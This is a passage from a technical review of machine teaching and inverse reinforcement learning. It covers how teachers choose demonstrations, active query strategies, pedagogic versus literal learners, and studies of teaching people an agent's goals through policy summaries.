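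They conclude that shared demonstrations can teach two learners if and only if the learners have the same optimal policy. The "only if" is too strong. Suppose there are two rooms, one warm and one cold, and the true reward favours the warm one. In the cold room, pressing left takes either learner to the warm room. In the warm room, learner A stays by pressing left and learner B by pressing right, so their optimal policies differ. But showing both learners the left press in the cold room is enough to teach them that the warm room is better, and each can then work out how to stay there. The teacher only has to avoid demonstrating in the states where the learners should act differently.

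Their algorithm shows the whole class every demonstration that suits all the learners and gives the rest individually. They measure effort as the number of demonstrated pairs divided by the number of states. In randomly generated environments, teaching two learners separately took an effort of 1.67, and the algorithm reduced this to 1.17, with no loss under either method. In a model of teaching people to brush their teeth, where one learner could not hold two objects at once, effort fell only from 0.9 to 0.8. Teaching that whole class as if everyone had the abilities of the more able learner, or of the less able one, always left some loss.

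### Which question to ask

In active IRL, where the learner chooses the states, most methods keep a posterior over rewards and use it to score each possible question. Brown and Niekum compared three scores:

- **Action entropy**, which Manuel Lopes and colleagues proposed in 2009, picks the state where the learner is least sure which action the demonstrator would take.
- **Information gain** picks the question whose answer should change the posterior the most.
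- **Value at risk** considers the loss that the learner's current policy would suffer under each plausible reward. It takes the 95th percentile of these losses for each starting state and picks the state where it is highest.

The three scores can disagree completely. Suppose a learner can ask about one of three unrelated forks, and the demonstrator never makes mistakes.

| What the learner believes | Action entropy | Expected information | Value at risk |
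|---|---|---|---|
| Both roads are certainly equally good | 1 bit | 0 bits | 0 |
| Either road may be better, and the wrong one costs 0.1 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0.1 |
| One road is better with 90% probability, and the wrong one costs 10 | 0.47 bits | 0.47 bits | 10 |

Entropy is the same at the first two forks, although asking about the first is useless. A learner that maximizes information gain asks about the second, where the answer hardly affects the return. One that maximizes value at risk asks about the third, but this measure can miss unlikely losses. If the chance of being wrong at the third fork were 4% instead of 10%, the 95th percentile of the loss would be zero, however large the possible loss.

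Brown and Niekum tested the scores on 100 random ten-by-ten grids with ten features. The learner asked about one state at a time and received an optimal trip from that state. After each answer, the learner adopted the most probable reward, and the researchers measured the resulting policy loss. For comparison, they gave another learner the trips that SCOT selected, in SCOT's order.

All the methods did about equally well on the first few questions. Later, entropy did no better than asking at random, which agrees with earlier findings in complex environments. Ties are a likely reason, since on a grid the same moves in a different order are often equally good. Information gain and value at risk did better, and value at risk came close to SCOT's sequence. That sequence is only an approximate benchmark, because SCOT is not designed to lower the loss as fast as possible.

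Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, adapt information gain to requests for longer trajectories, whereas most earlier methods asked for one action at a time. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the first guarantee for active IRL with demonstrators who make mistakes. Its method scores possible requests by how much information they are expected to give about whether the learner's policy is close to optimal, rather than about the whole reward function. The paper also shows that an earlier rule for requesting trajectories can prevent the learner from learning at all.

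In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the learner chooses the environment for each demonstration. It first cycles through all the available environments until its estimate is reliable, then chooses the one expected to provide the most information. It learned an equally transferable reward with up to five times fewer demonstrations than the methods it was compared with.

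### Why a teacher usually needs fewer examples

A learner has to choose its question before it knows the answer. Mirenzi and Admoni (2027), in *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning*, work out what this costs when each example is a pair of trajectories and the answer says which is better. If the learner gives one answer a probability of m, the information it can expect is

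−m log₂ m − (1 − m) log₂(1 − m),

which is at most one bit, when m is one half. In other words, the best question halves the remaining possibilities on average. A teacher who knows the true reward also knows the answer, so it can choose a pair that the learner would probably get wrong. If the correct answer rules out three quarters of what the learner considers possible, the learner gains two bits.

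A demonstration can carry more than one bit because it has more than two possible outcomes, but the learner still has to average over them because it doesn't know which one it will see. A teacher who knows the answer can need far fewer examples. If exactly one of 100 items is negative, as in Goldman and Kearns's class without the all-positive concept, a teacher only needs to show that item, while a learner who asks about one item at a time needs about 50 questions on average.

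In IRL the gap is often smaller, because an honest teacher and an active learner both choose little more than where a trip starts. A learner can often guess which starts are informative without knowing the reward. On the six-cell grid, it could ask about the top right cell because the routes from there differ the most, and a single trip from that cell is also SCOT's entire teaching set. This may be why value at risk came so close to SCOT.

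### Learners that report what they have understood

The teacher's advantage depends on knowing what the learner already believes. Mirenzi and Admoni study how this knowledge goes out of date when several people teach the same robot without seeing each other's lessons. In their simulations, four teachers took turns of two rounds each, using pairs of trajectories. To reach a set level of agreement with the true reward, the learner needed about 0.8 rounds per reward feature when every teacher knew the learner's current beliefs, and 1.1 when each teacher knew only their own lessons. A learner that chose its own questions needed 1.6.

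Their remedy is for the learner to tell each new teacher something it has understood, in the form of another pair of trajectories. The learner keeps a model of what the teacher thinks the learner believes, and reports the pair that would correct the most errors there. A summary of the learner's average belief may only repeat what the teacher already assumes. In one two-feature example, where a teacher has missed a lesson worth two bits, the targeted report recovers both bits and the summary recovers only 0.68. In the simulations, targeted reports brought the number of rounds down to about 0.95 per feature. With 20 or more features, summaries were no better than no report at all.

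Mirenzi and Admoni then had 101 people teach a simulated robot where to put a fork, a knife and a cup around a plate, taking turns with a simulated teacher whose lessons they could not see. The robot's final beliefs were closer to the true reward with targeted reports than with summaries or no reports, but the effects were small (0.24 and 0.30 standard deviations). In the rounds taught by people, targeted reports helped more than no reports but not measurably more than summaries. The learner chooses each report on the assumption that the teacher will take it in fully and update as the learner would, which a person may not do.

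## What changes when the learner knows it is being taught

The learners described so far look for rewards that would make the demonstrated actions optimal. A learner that knows a teacher chose the demonstration can also consider which rewards would have led the teacher to choose it. Rewards for which the teacher would have chosen a different demonstration become less likely.

Suppose a teacher on the six-cell grid may show only one trip, and picks the one that leaves the smallest share of the possible weights feasible. If the penalty for a grey cell is more than 2.539 times the penalty for a white one, the teacher shows the trip from the top right, on which the agent detours around the grey cell. If the grey penalty is between 1 and 2.539 times the white one, the agent crosses the grey cell on that trip, which leaves 18.8% of the possible weights feasible. A trip from the bottom middle or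 bottom right leaves only 12.5%, so the teacher shows one of those instead.

If the learner sees the trip from the bottom middle, it can infer from the trip alone that the penalty for grey is at least as large as the penalty for white. A learner that also knows how the teacher chooses trips can infer that the grey penalty is at most 2.539 times the white penalty, because otherwise the teacher would have chosen a trip starting in the top right. This upper bound reduces the feasible share from 12.5% to 7.6%.

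The same inference fails if nobody chose the trip. An agent with weights (−1, −4) that happened to start in the bottom middle would make the same moves, and the learner would rule out the true weights. Starting from the top right, the learner would then wrongly cross the grey cell. The accuracy of the extra inference therefore depends on how well the learner understands the way demonstrators choose their trips.

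### How people show a task

Ho and colleagues built a model of this choice in their 2016 paper. It has three layers, where ξ is a trajectory:

1. A demonstrator who is just doing the task is Boltzmann-rational, which gives each trajectory a probability P_doing(ξ | R).
2. An observer who assumes such a demonstrator applies Bayes' rule: P_observing(R | ξ) ∝ P_doing(ξ | R) P(R).
3. A demonstrator who is showing the task picks trajectories by what this observer would infer: P_showing(ξ | R) ∝ P_observing(R | ξ)^α.

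At α = 0 the demonstrator picks at random, and as α grows it settles on the trajectory that best reveals the reward.

For example, an agent starts in the bottom middle of a grid with two rows and three columns, and its goal is either the top left or the top right corner. It can reach the top left by going up and then left, or left and then up. Suppose an agent doing the task takes each route 45% of the time, while an agent heading for the other corner takes the up-first route by mistake 5% of the time and the left-first route 1% of the time. An observer who sees the up-first route is then 90% sure that the goal is the top left, and one who sees the left-first route is 98% sure. At α = 1 a showing demonstrator only slightly prefers to go left first (49% to 45%), but at α = 10 it does so 70% of the time.

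In the first experiment by Ho and colleagues, 59 people moved through a grid with three possible goals. One group earned a bonus for reaching the goal, and the other for how well a partner did after watching them. The model predicts that the second group will approach two of the goals from the side that best distinguishes them from the rest. They did so 1.82 times per goal on average, compared with 1.05 times in the first group. For the third goal, the model predicts no difference between the groups, but the second group swerved in more trials (0.83 against 0.26). Ho and colleagues suggest that people swerved to signal that they were now heading straight for that goal.

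The second experiment used rewards that carry over to new grids. Tiles came in three colours, and each colour was either safe or deducted 2 points, which makes eight possible reward functions. All 58 participants knew which colours were safe and earned points for reaching a goal tile. Half of them also knew that a partner would watch their moves and then use those moves as a guide on a different grid.

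People doing the task took efficient routes. People showing it visited a greater variety of safe colours, stayed on coloured tiles when they could have used plain white ones, and looped back and forth. They revisited tiles 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 times for people doing the task. The two groups won about the same number of points, because looping over safe tiles didn't lose any. People might show less if every step lost them points.

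The earlier finding that standard IRL learns better from such demonstrations also comes with a condition, because Ho and colleagues told the algorithm that only the goal tile could have a positive reward. Without that constraint, a learner that takes the demonstrator literally might infer that the looping itself was rewarded.

The 2016 model also ignores what a trajectory costs the demonstrator. Ho, Littman and colleagues (2018), in *Effectively Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations*, corrected this by giving the demonstrator a combined reward at each step,

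R(s, a, s′) + κ(b′(R) − b(R)),

where b(R) and b′(R) are the probabilities that a literal observer gives to the true reward before and after the step, and κ is how much the demonstrator cares about teaching. A more sophisticated observer can then run Bayesian inference on this demonstrator instead of on one who is just doing the task.

They also tested whether people learn more when they know that someone is teaching them. New participants each watched one of the 464 recorded demonstrations and judged which colours were safe. Half of them read that the demonstrator was trying to show them, whether or not this was true. Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2020), in *Communication in Action*, give the fuller analysis. Demonstrations from the showing group raised the odds of a correct judgement by a factor of 1.5, while the message about the demonstrator's intention raised them by a factor of only 1.14.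 (Both papers describe these as increases in accuracy, but they come from a logistic regression, which measures odds.)

So most of the gain came from the teacher's choices and little from the learner's knowledge of them. The message did not help measurably more when it was true than when it was false, so it may have worked partly by making people watch more closely.

### How well untrained people choose

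People change their behaviour when they try to teach, but that is not enough for a learner that assumes its teacher is good. Cakmak and Lopes measured how close people come to the best choice on the four navigation tasks they had used to test their algorithm. They recruited 80 people online, ten for each combination of task and instructions. When a participant clicked on a square, the program drew the optimal route from there, so people chose only the starting points and could not make mistakes along the way.

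The "natural" group read instructions to choose the most informative paths. The "guided" group also read that a path is informative if it shows all types of terrain and starts where the alternatives are nearly as good. Everyone could win $4 for training the best learner with the fewest examples.

| Task | Optimal teachers (natural) | Optimal teachers (guided) | Rewards left (natural) | Rewards left (guided) | Rewards left (best possible) |
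|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both terrains cost the same | 3 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 34% | 31% | 16% |
| Dark terrain costs more | 0 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 54% | 30% | 0.06% |
| Two equal targets | 2 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 23% | 11% | 3.5% |
| One target is worth more | 0 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 39% | 24% | 2.7% |

Five of 40 people taught optimally without guidance, compared with 17 of 40 with it. Guidance reduced the remaining volume on every task, but with ten people per group the difference was statistically significant only on the task where dark terrain had a lower reward. (The paper's text attributes the significant result to the task with two equal targets, which doesn't match the statistics in its table.) On the dark-terrain task, the guided group still left 500 times as much volume as the best demonstration. Common mistakes were assuming that the longest path is the most informative and starting very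 close to the goal.

The measure understates how well some participants taught. On the task with a penalty for crossing dark terrain, three guided participants missed the best starting point but chose paths through the same decisive junction. Still, most participants were not the kind of teacher a learner assumes when it reasons that "a good teacher would have started elsewhere."

### An algorithm that expects good teaching

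Brown and Niekum built such a learner anyway, called Bayesian Information-Optimal IRL (BIO-IRL). It multiplies the likelihood from standard Bayesian IRL by a factor for the demonstration set as a whole:

P(D | R) ∝ exp(−λ · infoGap(D, R)) · Π P(a | s, R),

where the product runs over the demonstrated state-action pairs. To compute the information gap for a candidate reward R, the learner does the following.

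1. Find the optimal policy under R and the half-spaces that define its behavioural equivalence class.
2. Run SCOT to find what a good teacher of R would have shown, and keep as many of its trajectories as D contains.
3. Score both D and SCOT's selection by how closely their half-spaces match those of the class. The similarity of two half-spaces is 1 minus the angle between them divided by 180°.
4. Take the absolute difference between the two scores.

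The constant λ represents how confident the learner is that the demonstrations are informative. At λ = 0, BIO-IRL is the same as standard Bayesian IRL.

The weights (−1, −4) and (−1, −2) both make every move optimal in the earlier trip from the bottom middle of the six-cell grid, so a learner that assumes an almost perfect demonstrator cannot tell them apart. Under (−1, −4), the trip gives one of the two half-spaces exactly and misses the other by 23.5°, so its average similarity is 0.935. SCOT's trip from the top right scores 1, which leaves a gap of 0.065. Under (−1, −2), SCOT needs two trips, and the gap is zero if it lists the one from the bottom middle first. In that case, the extra factor favours (−1, −2) by 1.9 to 1 at λ = 10 and by about 680 to 1 at λ = 100.

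SCOT could equally well list the trip from the top right first, which would make the gap under (−1, −2) 0.05. The learner's trip would then be more informative than SCOT's by this measure, but BIO-IRL would still penalise the trip because it uses the absolute difference. The odds at λ = 100 would fall to about 5 to 1, so the strength of BIO-IRL's conclusion can depend on how SCOT breaks a tie.

Brown and Niekum illustrate BIO-IRL with a row of orange, white and black states, where the agent can move left or right. The learner sees one demonstration that fits several policies, and standard Bayesian IRL gives them all the same likelihood. BIO-IRL singles out the policy of an agent that likes orange and black equally and prefers both to white. If the agent had preferred black to everything else, for instance, a good teacher would have moved from the left end all the way to the right.

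The larger test of BIO-IRL is a simulated sorting task in which a ball starts at one of 36 positions on a table and has to go into one of four bins. The reward has five features, one for each bin and one for the table. SCOT selected demonstrations for each of 50 random rewards, and BIO-IRL and standard Bayesian IRL received them one at a time. BIO-IRL needed fewer demonstrations to reach a good policy, measured by both wrong actions and policy loss. But its λ was set to 100, and its teacher was SCOT, the teacher it expected. The test therefore shows how much the assumption helps when it is true, but not how much worse BIO-IRL would do with a different teacher.

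### Teaching as a game with a shared payoff

Comparing the two possible errors requires a payoff that depends on both the demonstrator and the learner. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defines a game in which a person knows the reward, a robot does not, and both receive the person's reward. In its example, the person first makes two items, and the robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. A person who puts 51% of the weight on paperclips would make two paperclips if alone. The robot would infer a strong preference and make 90 paperclips, worth 45.9. If the person instead makes one of each, they lose 0.02 on their own items, but the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. Ordinary IRL is therefore the robot's best response to a person who acts as if alone, but a person who knows the robot uses IRL can do better by acting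 differently.

In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) use games of this kind to ask whether it is worse to take a teacher literally or to mistake someone who is just doing the task for a teacher. They define four players.

- The literal demonstrator H₀ does the task.
- The literal learner R₀ responds to H₀ in the best possible way.
- The pedagogic demonstrator H₁ does at least as well with R₀ as H₀ would.
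- The pedagogic learner R₁ responds to H₁ in the best possible way.

With U for the shared payoff, they prove that

U(H₁, R₁) ≥ U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁).

The first inequality holds because R₁ is the best response to H₁, the second because H₁ improves on H₀ when the learner is literal, and the third because R₀ is the best response to H₀. The second payoff is therefore at least as large as the fourth, so a literal learner with a teacher does at least as well as a pedagogic learner with someone who isn't teaching.

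In their example, a robot has to learn whether it may walk on the grass, and already knows that the pavement is fine. If grass is allowed, a literal person is equally likely to take either route, while a teacher always takes the grass to make the point. Suppose that grass is allowed half the time and the robot sees someone take the pavement. A literal robot concludes that grass is allowed with probability 1/3. A pedagogic robot is certain that it is forbidden. If we score each robot by the squared error of its probability, where lower is better, the averages are:

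| | Literal robot | Pedagogic robot |
|---|---|---|
| Person is teaching | 0.056 | 0 |
| Person is just walking | 0.167 | 0.25 |

A literal robot misses some information when it learns from a teacher. If a pedagogic robot watches an ordinary walker who could have used the grass but didn't, it becomes certain of something false.

The theorem holds for any task and any shared payoff. It assumes that the learner responds perfectly to the demonstrator it has in mind, and that people's attempts to teach never make things worse for a literal learner. The second assumption can fail if, for example, a literal learner takes a teacher's loops as a sign that looping earns reward.

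### What happened with real demonstrations

Milli and Dragan tested the ranking on the demonstrations from the coloured-tile experiment. Each robot inferred which of the eight reward functions was true, using the 2018 versions of the doing and showing models. As the theorem predicts, the pedagogic robot did worse with people who were doing the task than the literal robot did with people who were teaching. But with people who were teaching, the pedagogic robot also did slightly worse than the literal one, though the difference was not statistically significant. The theorem implies it should do at least as well. The pedagogic robot did do better with simulated teachers who followed the model exactly, so its poorer result with real teachers came from how they differ from the model.

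One difference is that not everyone in the teaching group taught. The pedagogic model fitted 70% of them better, and the literal model fitted the rest better. When Milli and Dragan simulated a population with this mixture, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell by about ten percentage points, to 90%, and the literal robot's hardly changed. The mixture explains only part of the result, because at 90% the pedagogic robot would still have been more accurate than the literal one. People must also have departed from the model in other ways that lowered the pedagogic robot's accuracy more than the literal robot's.

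Giving the robot a better model of people does not always help it infer the reward. A mixture of literal and pedagogic behaviour predicted the teaching group's actions far better than either model alone, but the robot that used it guessed the reward no more accurately. Milli and Dragan show how this can happen with a small example that has two rewards and three possible demonstrations. The first demonstration occurs only under reward A, the third only under reward B, and the second under both. In the example's data, the second demonstration came from B twice and from A once.

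- One model gets the frequencies under B right, and treats the second demonstration as equally likely under A and B.
- The other overstates how often B leads to the second demonstration, and so treats that demonstration as evidence for B.

The first model makes the observed demonstrations four times as likely. Yet the second gives a higher probability to the true rewards, 4/27 compared with 1/8, because only the ambiguous demonstration requires any inference, and there it leans the right way. (The paper misprints the 4/27 as 8/81, which would reverse the conclusion.)

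### When each assumption pays

The theorem does not imply that a learner should always take people literally. Its main comparison changes the demonstrator as well as the learner, and a designer can choose only the learner. With a true teacher, the pedagogic learner does at least as well, and with a literal demonstrator, the literal learner does. Let G be the gain from expecting teaching when it occurs and L the loss from expecting it when it doesn't. If a fraction p of demonstrators are teachers, expecting teaching pays when

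p > L / (G + L).

In the grass example, G is 0.056 and L is 0.083, so more than 60% of people would have to be teaching. The threshold depends on the stakes, and it drops to one third if the robot instead gains 3 by crossing permitted grass and loses 1 by crossing forbidden grass. The theorem does guarantee a better worst case for the literal learner, which never does worse than U(H₀, R₀) with either kind of person.

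Assuming that demonstrations are meant to teach therefore makes most sense when they are few and come from a program whose selection rule the learner knows, as in the ball-sorting test. *Pragmatically Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations in Multi-Goal Environments* (2022) similarly reports that artificial learners that adapted to an artificial teacher's way of demonstrating resolved more of the ambiguity when the teacher gave only a few demonstrations. For recordings of people who did not know anyone would learn from them, the literal reading is the obvious choice. It is also safer for untrained people who try to teach, at least until a model of them improves the learner's guesses and not just its predictions.

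A learner can also treat the demonstrator's intention as unknown. *Enabling Robots to Infer How End-Users Teach and Learn Through Human-Robot Interaction* (Losey and O'Malley, 2019) proposes a robot that infers how its user teaches instead of assuming one strategy. On the six-cell grid, suppose half of all demonstrators are teachers and the rest start in a random cell. The trip from the bottom middle then has probability 0.1 under (−1, −4) and 0.35 under (−1, −2). If the two were equally likely beforehand, the learner now favours (−1, −2) by 3.5 to 1. It does not rule out (−1, −4), so one later trip from the top right can still correct it.

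## Showing people what an agent is after

An engineer who certifies a delivery robot needs to know when it will cross mud and when it will take a detour. The robot could display its reward weights, but *Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Admoni and Simmons, 2022) points out that it is hard for a person to work out the best behaviour from a list of numbers. A demonstration, with the robot as teacher and the person as learner, may be easier to follow.

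### Two ways to build a policy summary

A policy summary is a small set of state-action pairs that shows a person how an agent behaves. *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization* (Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes two ways to build one.

One way to show people what an agent is after is to use a heuristic to pick important or diverse states. A state can count as important if a wrong action there would greatly reduce the agent's expected reward, measured by the difference in Q-value between the best and worst actions. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes some methods that also include the moves around each chosen state to give the viewer context.

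The other way is machine teaching. The program assumes a model M of how the person generalises from examples, and looks for the set T of k state-action pairs that achieves the

maximum ρ(π̂(T, M), π*), subject to |T| = k.

Here π* is the agent's policy, π̂(T, M) is the policy that the person would reconstruct from the summary, and ρ measures how similar the two are. The number of demonstrations is fixed because a person will look at only a limited number of examples, whereas Brown and Niekum fixed the acceptable loss and minimised the number of demonstrations.

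The two approaches can choose very different states. On the six-cell grid with weights (−1, −4), they compare as follows:

| Start of the trip | Return lost by taking the worst action there | Share of rewards still feasible after the trip |
|---|---|---|
| Grey cell | 3.51 | 23.8% |
| Bottom middle | 2.70 | 12.5% |
| Bottom left | 1.54 | 50% |
| Top right | 1.31 | 4.9% |
| Bottom right | 1.25 | 12.5% |

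The heuristic picks the grey cell and ranks the top right fourth, although the detour from the top right is the most informative for an IRL learner. This is because the heuristic favors states where some alternative is terrible, while close choices reveal the most about the reward. The heuristic may still suit a viewer who mainly wants to see what the agent does when a mistake would have serious consequences.

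### Teaching a driving style

Huang, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives*, tried machine teaching with a simulated self-driving car. Its reward was a weighted sum of features such as closeness to another car, acceleration and distance from its goal. On an empty road, a cautious car and an aggressive one behave alike. When the car has to enter a lane where another car is driving, it must either speed up and merge in front or slow down and merge behind, and its choice reveals how it trades safety against efficiency. The program searched 21,216 traffic situations for the most revealing ones.

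An exact IRL learner rules out every reward whose best trajectory differs at all from the one it saw. In this simulator, the program found a situation in which each rival reward led to at least a slightly different trajectory, so one example was enough to teach such a learner. A person would not notice most of those differences. Huang and colleagues therefore modelled learners who make approximate inferences. These learners compare the observed trajectory ξ with ξ_w, the best trajectory under candidate weights w, and use the distance d between them in one of two ways:

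- An all-or-nothing learner keeps w if d(ξ_w, ξ) ≤ τ and drops it otherwise.
- A gradual learner multiplies the probability of w by exp(−λd(ξ_w, ξ)).

The distance between two trajectories could be measured by their difference in reward, their average physical distance, or whether they follow the same strategy, such as merging in front. Gradual learning with the reward distance is equivalent to maximum-entropy IRL. The two kinds of learner behave identically with the strategy distance, so the six combinations of learner and distance gave five distinct approximate models.

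In the study, 161 of 191 participants remained after an attention check. Each watched examples chosen for one of these five models or for the exact learner. For each of six new situations, they then picked which of four trajectories best matched the car's style and rated their confidence. Their score was the confidence rating, counted as negative if they picked wrongly.

People did best with examples chosen for an all-or-nothing learner who judges by physical distance. They scored significantly higher than people who saw the single example chosen for the exact learner (p = 0.025). But this learner model was the best of five, and the comparison did not correct for that selection, so the evidence is weaker than the p-value suggests. The number of examples alone probably does not explain the advantage, since it had almost no correlation with the scores (r = 0.03).

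For a tougher comparison, Huang and colleagues showed 28 more people the car in eight random situations. The best model's examples did not teach people significantly better than these random ones (p = 0.23). The researchers found a likely reason in people's errors. People who had seen the car use only one strategy, such as merging in front, did worse on tests of the opposite strategy than people who had seen neither. They seemed to assume the car always used the strategy they had seen.

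Huang and colleagues then added examples until every strategy appeared at least once. The model's examples now significantly outperformed the random ones (p = 0.049), again without a correction for multiple comparisons. Random examples that covered every strategy did not (p = 0.159). However, the six tests also covered the strategies one by one, so participants with full coverage had seen an example like each test. That would help someone who imitates as much as someone who infers a reward. Huang and colleagues suggest that people may partly learn the policy directly. In the journal version, Huang, Held and colleagues (2019) conclude that the candidate models do not fully capture how people extrapolate.

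### When the summary does not suit the reader

Lage and colleagues tested what happens if people imitate an agent without inferring its goal. Their simulated imitator predicts the action in an unseen state from an average over neighbouring states, weighted by similarity. To build a summary for this imitator, a program repeatedly adds the state-action pair that leaves the fewest wrong predictions in the remaining states. For someone who uses maximum-entropy IRL, the program selects trajectories with SCOT, then trims the set or adds random trajectories to reach the required length.

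The experiments tested the imitator and the IRL reader on both kinds of summary in three settings: a nine-by-nine grid with coloured squares, a small version of Pac-Man, and a simulator of HIV treatment in which the agent observes six biomarkers and decides whether to give each of two drugs. The imitator predicted actions better in Pac-Man and the HIV simulator, and the IRL reader did better on the grid. Each reader nearly always did better with the summary built for it, often by a wide margin, but in Pac-Man the IRL reader did about equally well with either.

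Lage and colleagues then recruited 147 people for the grid and the HIV simulator, and disguised the names of the disease, drugs and biomarkers. Each person studied one summary and predicted the agent's action in nine new states. The table compares their average accuracy with that of the simulated readers on the same nine states.

| Setting and summary | Simulated imitator | Simulated IRL reader | People |
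|---|---|---|---|
| HIV, built for imitation | 67% | 33% | 45% |
| HIV, built for IRL | 33% | 78% | 33% |
| Grid, built for imitation | 78% | 22% | 38% |
| Grid, built for IRL | 11% | 100% | 37% |

Random guessing would score 25% in the HIV simulator and 20% on the grid.

In the HIV simulator, people did significantly better with the summary built for imitation. This fits how they said they decided, since 78% described imitating, for example by looking for the case with the most similar blood levels, and only one person described anything like IRL.

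This is good evidence about those two summaries but weaker evidence about the two methods. Each condition had only one summary, so the statistical test covers variation between people and not between summaries. The imitation summary had twelve separate cases, while the IRL summary had sequences of three, which may have shown less variety. Lage and colleagues also chose the summaries and test states so that a mismatch would hurt the simulated readers. Over all the unseen states, the simulated imitator scored 76% with the IRL summary and 89% with its own, a much smaller gap than on the nine test states.

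On the grid, the two summaries produced the same accuracy. People who described inferring a goal did no better with the IRL summary than with the imitation summary, although the simulation predicts 100% accuracy with the first and 22% with the second. This is evidence against explaining the tie by a mixture of imitators and goal-inferrers, with each summary helping one group and hurting the other. Matching the summary to the reader therefore helped people in only one of the two settings.

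On the grid, scores did vary with how people said they had reasoned. The 20 who described inferring a goal averaged 66%, compared with 27% for the 11 who described imitating. The other answers were too vague to classify, but the overall averages imply that the people who gave them also scored about 27%.

Instructing people to look for a goal might not raise their scores, because nobody assigned participants to a way of reasoning. Someone who understands the agent will both answer well and be able to describe its goal afterwards. One researcher classified the descriptions and a second checked them, so the labels were not independent. Some participants used features that the agent ignored. One thought it was heading for the centre of the screen, although the instructions said that only colour mattered.

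### Making examples easier to learn from

Even people who reason about rewards may need different examples from an ideal IRL learner. In *Machine Teaching for Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Lee, Admoni and Simmons ran two studies, with 162 participants in total, on three small grid games. In one game, a robot delivers a package and avoids mud if the detour is short enough. In another, it can pick up a skateboard that lowers the penalty for each later move. Participants knew which features affected the reward but not their weights. Abstract shapes replaced the mud and the skateboard, so participants couldn't rely on what they knew about the real things.

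The first study compared SCOT's demonstrations with the same number of less informative ones. The 54 participants then drew the robot's best route in new environments:

| Demonstrations | Optimal routes |
|---|---|
| Most informative (SCOT) | 61% |
| Medium information | 65% |
| Low information | 67% |

SCOT's examples had no statistically significant advantage. People also tended to rate the more informative sets as less informative. With only two or three demonstrations per game, an ideal IRL learner could work out everything SCOT's set implies, but a person may need a few easier or repeated examples first.

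The second study, with 108 participants, tested whether the order of the demonstrations helps people learn. Everyone saw five demonstrations per game. One group saw them from least to most informative, a form of scaffolding (support that helps learners build up to a hard task). Another group saw them in the reverse order, and a third saw only highly informative ones. The three groups did about equally well overall. On the hardest tests, the third group did better than the scaffolded group (46% against 34%). The hard tests resembled the demonstrations the third group had seen, so Lee and colleagues suspect that some people were imitating them.

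Simplifying the pictures worked better. For half the participants, the program removed clutter and made consecutive demonstrations as similar as possible, so a new patch of mud might be the only visible reason the robot changed its route. On the hardest tests, these participants found 45% of the optimal routes, compared with 31% for those who saw cluttered, dissimilar examples. Simplification made no significant difference on easier tests. Yet people rated the simplified examples as more puzzling and more effortful, possibly because they couldn't rewatch earlier demonstrations and sometimes mistook two similar environments for the same one, so the robot seemed to behave inconsistently.

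IRL was more useful for predicting which tests people would find hard. If only a small range of reward weights makes a route optimal, a person needs to know the weights precisely to predict that route. Participants in the two studies predicted 89% of the optimal routes on tests that were easy by this measure, 68% on medium ones and 36% on hard ones.

### The alternatives people have in mind

What a demonstration teaches depends on which other route the viewer expected. The delivery robot described earlier takes two extra steps to avoid mud, but crosses two patches of it when avoiding them would take four. A person who has seen only the shorter detour may expect the robot to take the longer one too. SCOT instead uses alternatives that change one action and then return to the robot's optimal policy. Here, such a change produces a route that avoids the mud at first but crosses it later, which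 no reward in this game would make optimal.

In their 2022 paper, Lee and colleagues replaced these alternatives with ones a person might plausibly expect. Their program does the following:

1. Represent the person's current beliefs as a set of possible reward weights.
2. Sample some weights from this set and find the best route under each one.
3. Compare each of those routes with the robot's actual route, which gives a half-space of weights that the person should now accept.
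4. Show the demonstration that would shrink the set the most, update the set, and repeat.

They tested the method on 216 people, of whom they excluded four as outliers. The comparison group saw demonstrations chosen with one-action alternatives. On average the two methods did about equally well, but the new one helped on hard tests and hurt on easy ones:

| Method | Easy tests | Hard tests |
|---|---|---|
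| One-action alternatives | 90% | 37% |
| Alternatives a person might expect | 83% | 44% |

Half of each group also learned about the features gradually, starting with demonstrations that involved only two of the three. Among people taught with the new method, those who learned gradually scored 91% on easy tests, compared with 75% for those who didn't. The loss on easy tests therefore came entirely from people who learned about all the features at once. A demonstration chosen to contradict what someone expects may be too hard to interpret if it changes several beliefs together. However, people who learned gradually with the new method reported more mental effort than any other group.

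The program also never checked whether its model of the viewer was right. After each demonstration, it moved on to the next as if the viewer had drawn every intended conclusion.

### Testing between lessons

*Closed-loop Teaching via Demonstrations to Improve Policy Transparency*, a 2024 paper by the same three researchers, adds tests during teaching. After each lesson, the person predicts the robot's route in a new environment. If the prediction is wrong, the program shows the correct route, gives another demonstration aimed at that mistake and tests again. After a second failure, it keeps giving tests and corrections until the person predicts a route correctly.

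The program tracks what the person might believe with a particle filter, a large sample of possible reward weights whose probabilities it updates after every demonstration and answer. Each demonstration or answer defines a half-space of weights consistent with it. Weights inside the half-space keep their probabilities relative to one another, while those outside lose probability exponentially with their distance from it. An exact IRL model would permanently rule out the weights outside, so it could not represent a person who fails a test on something an earlier demonstration was supposed to have taught.

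The analysis covered 204 of the study's 206 participants, in three equal groups. The median number of demonstrations and tests combined was the same in every group, so the group without tests saw more demonstrations. The score is how much less reward a person's route earned than the optimal route, averaged over two games.

| Teaching method | Average reward lost |
|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 0.42 |
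| Demonstrations, tests and corrections | 0.29 |
| The same, with extra demonstrations and tests after mistakes | 0.24 |

The full method reduced the loss by 43% compared with demonstrations alone. Most of the benefit came in the harder skateboard game, where the loss fell from 0.62 to 0.33. The middle group did not differ significantly from either of the others, so it's unclear how much of the gain came from tailored demonstrations and how much from practising on tests like the final ones. Judging by the averages, practice and corrections seem to account for a large part of it.

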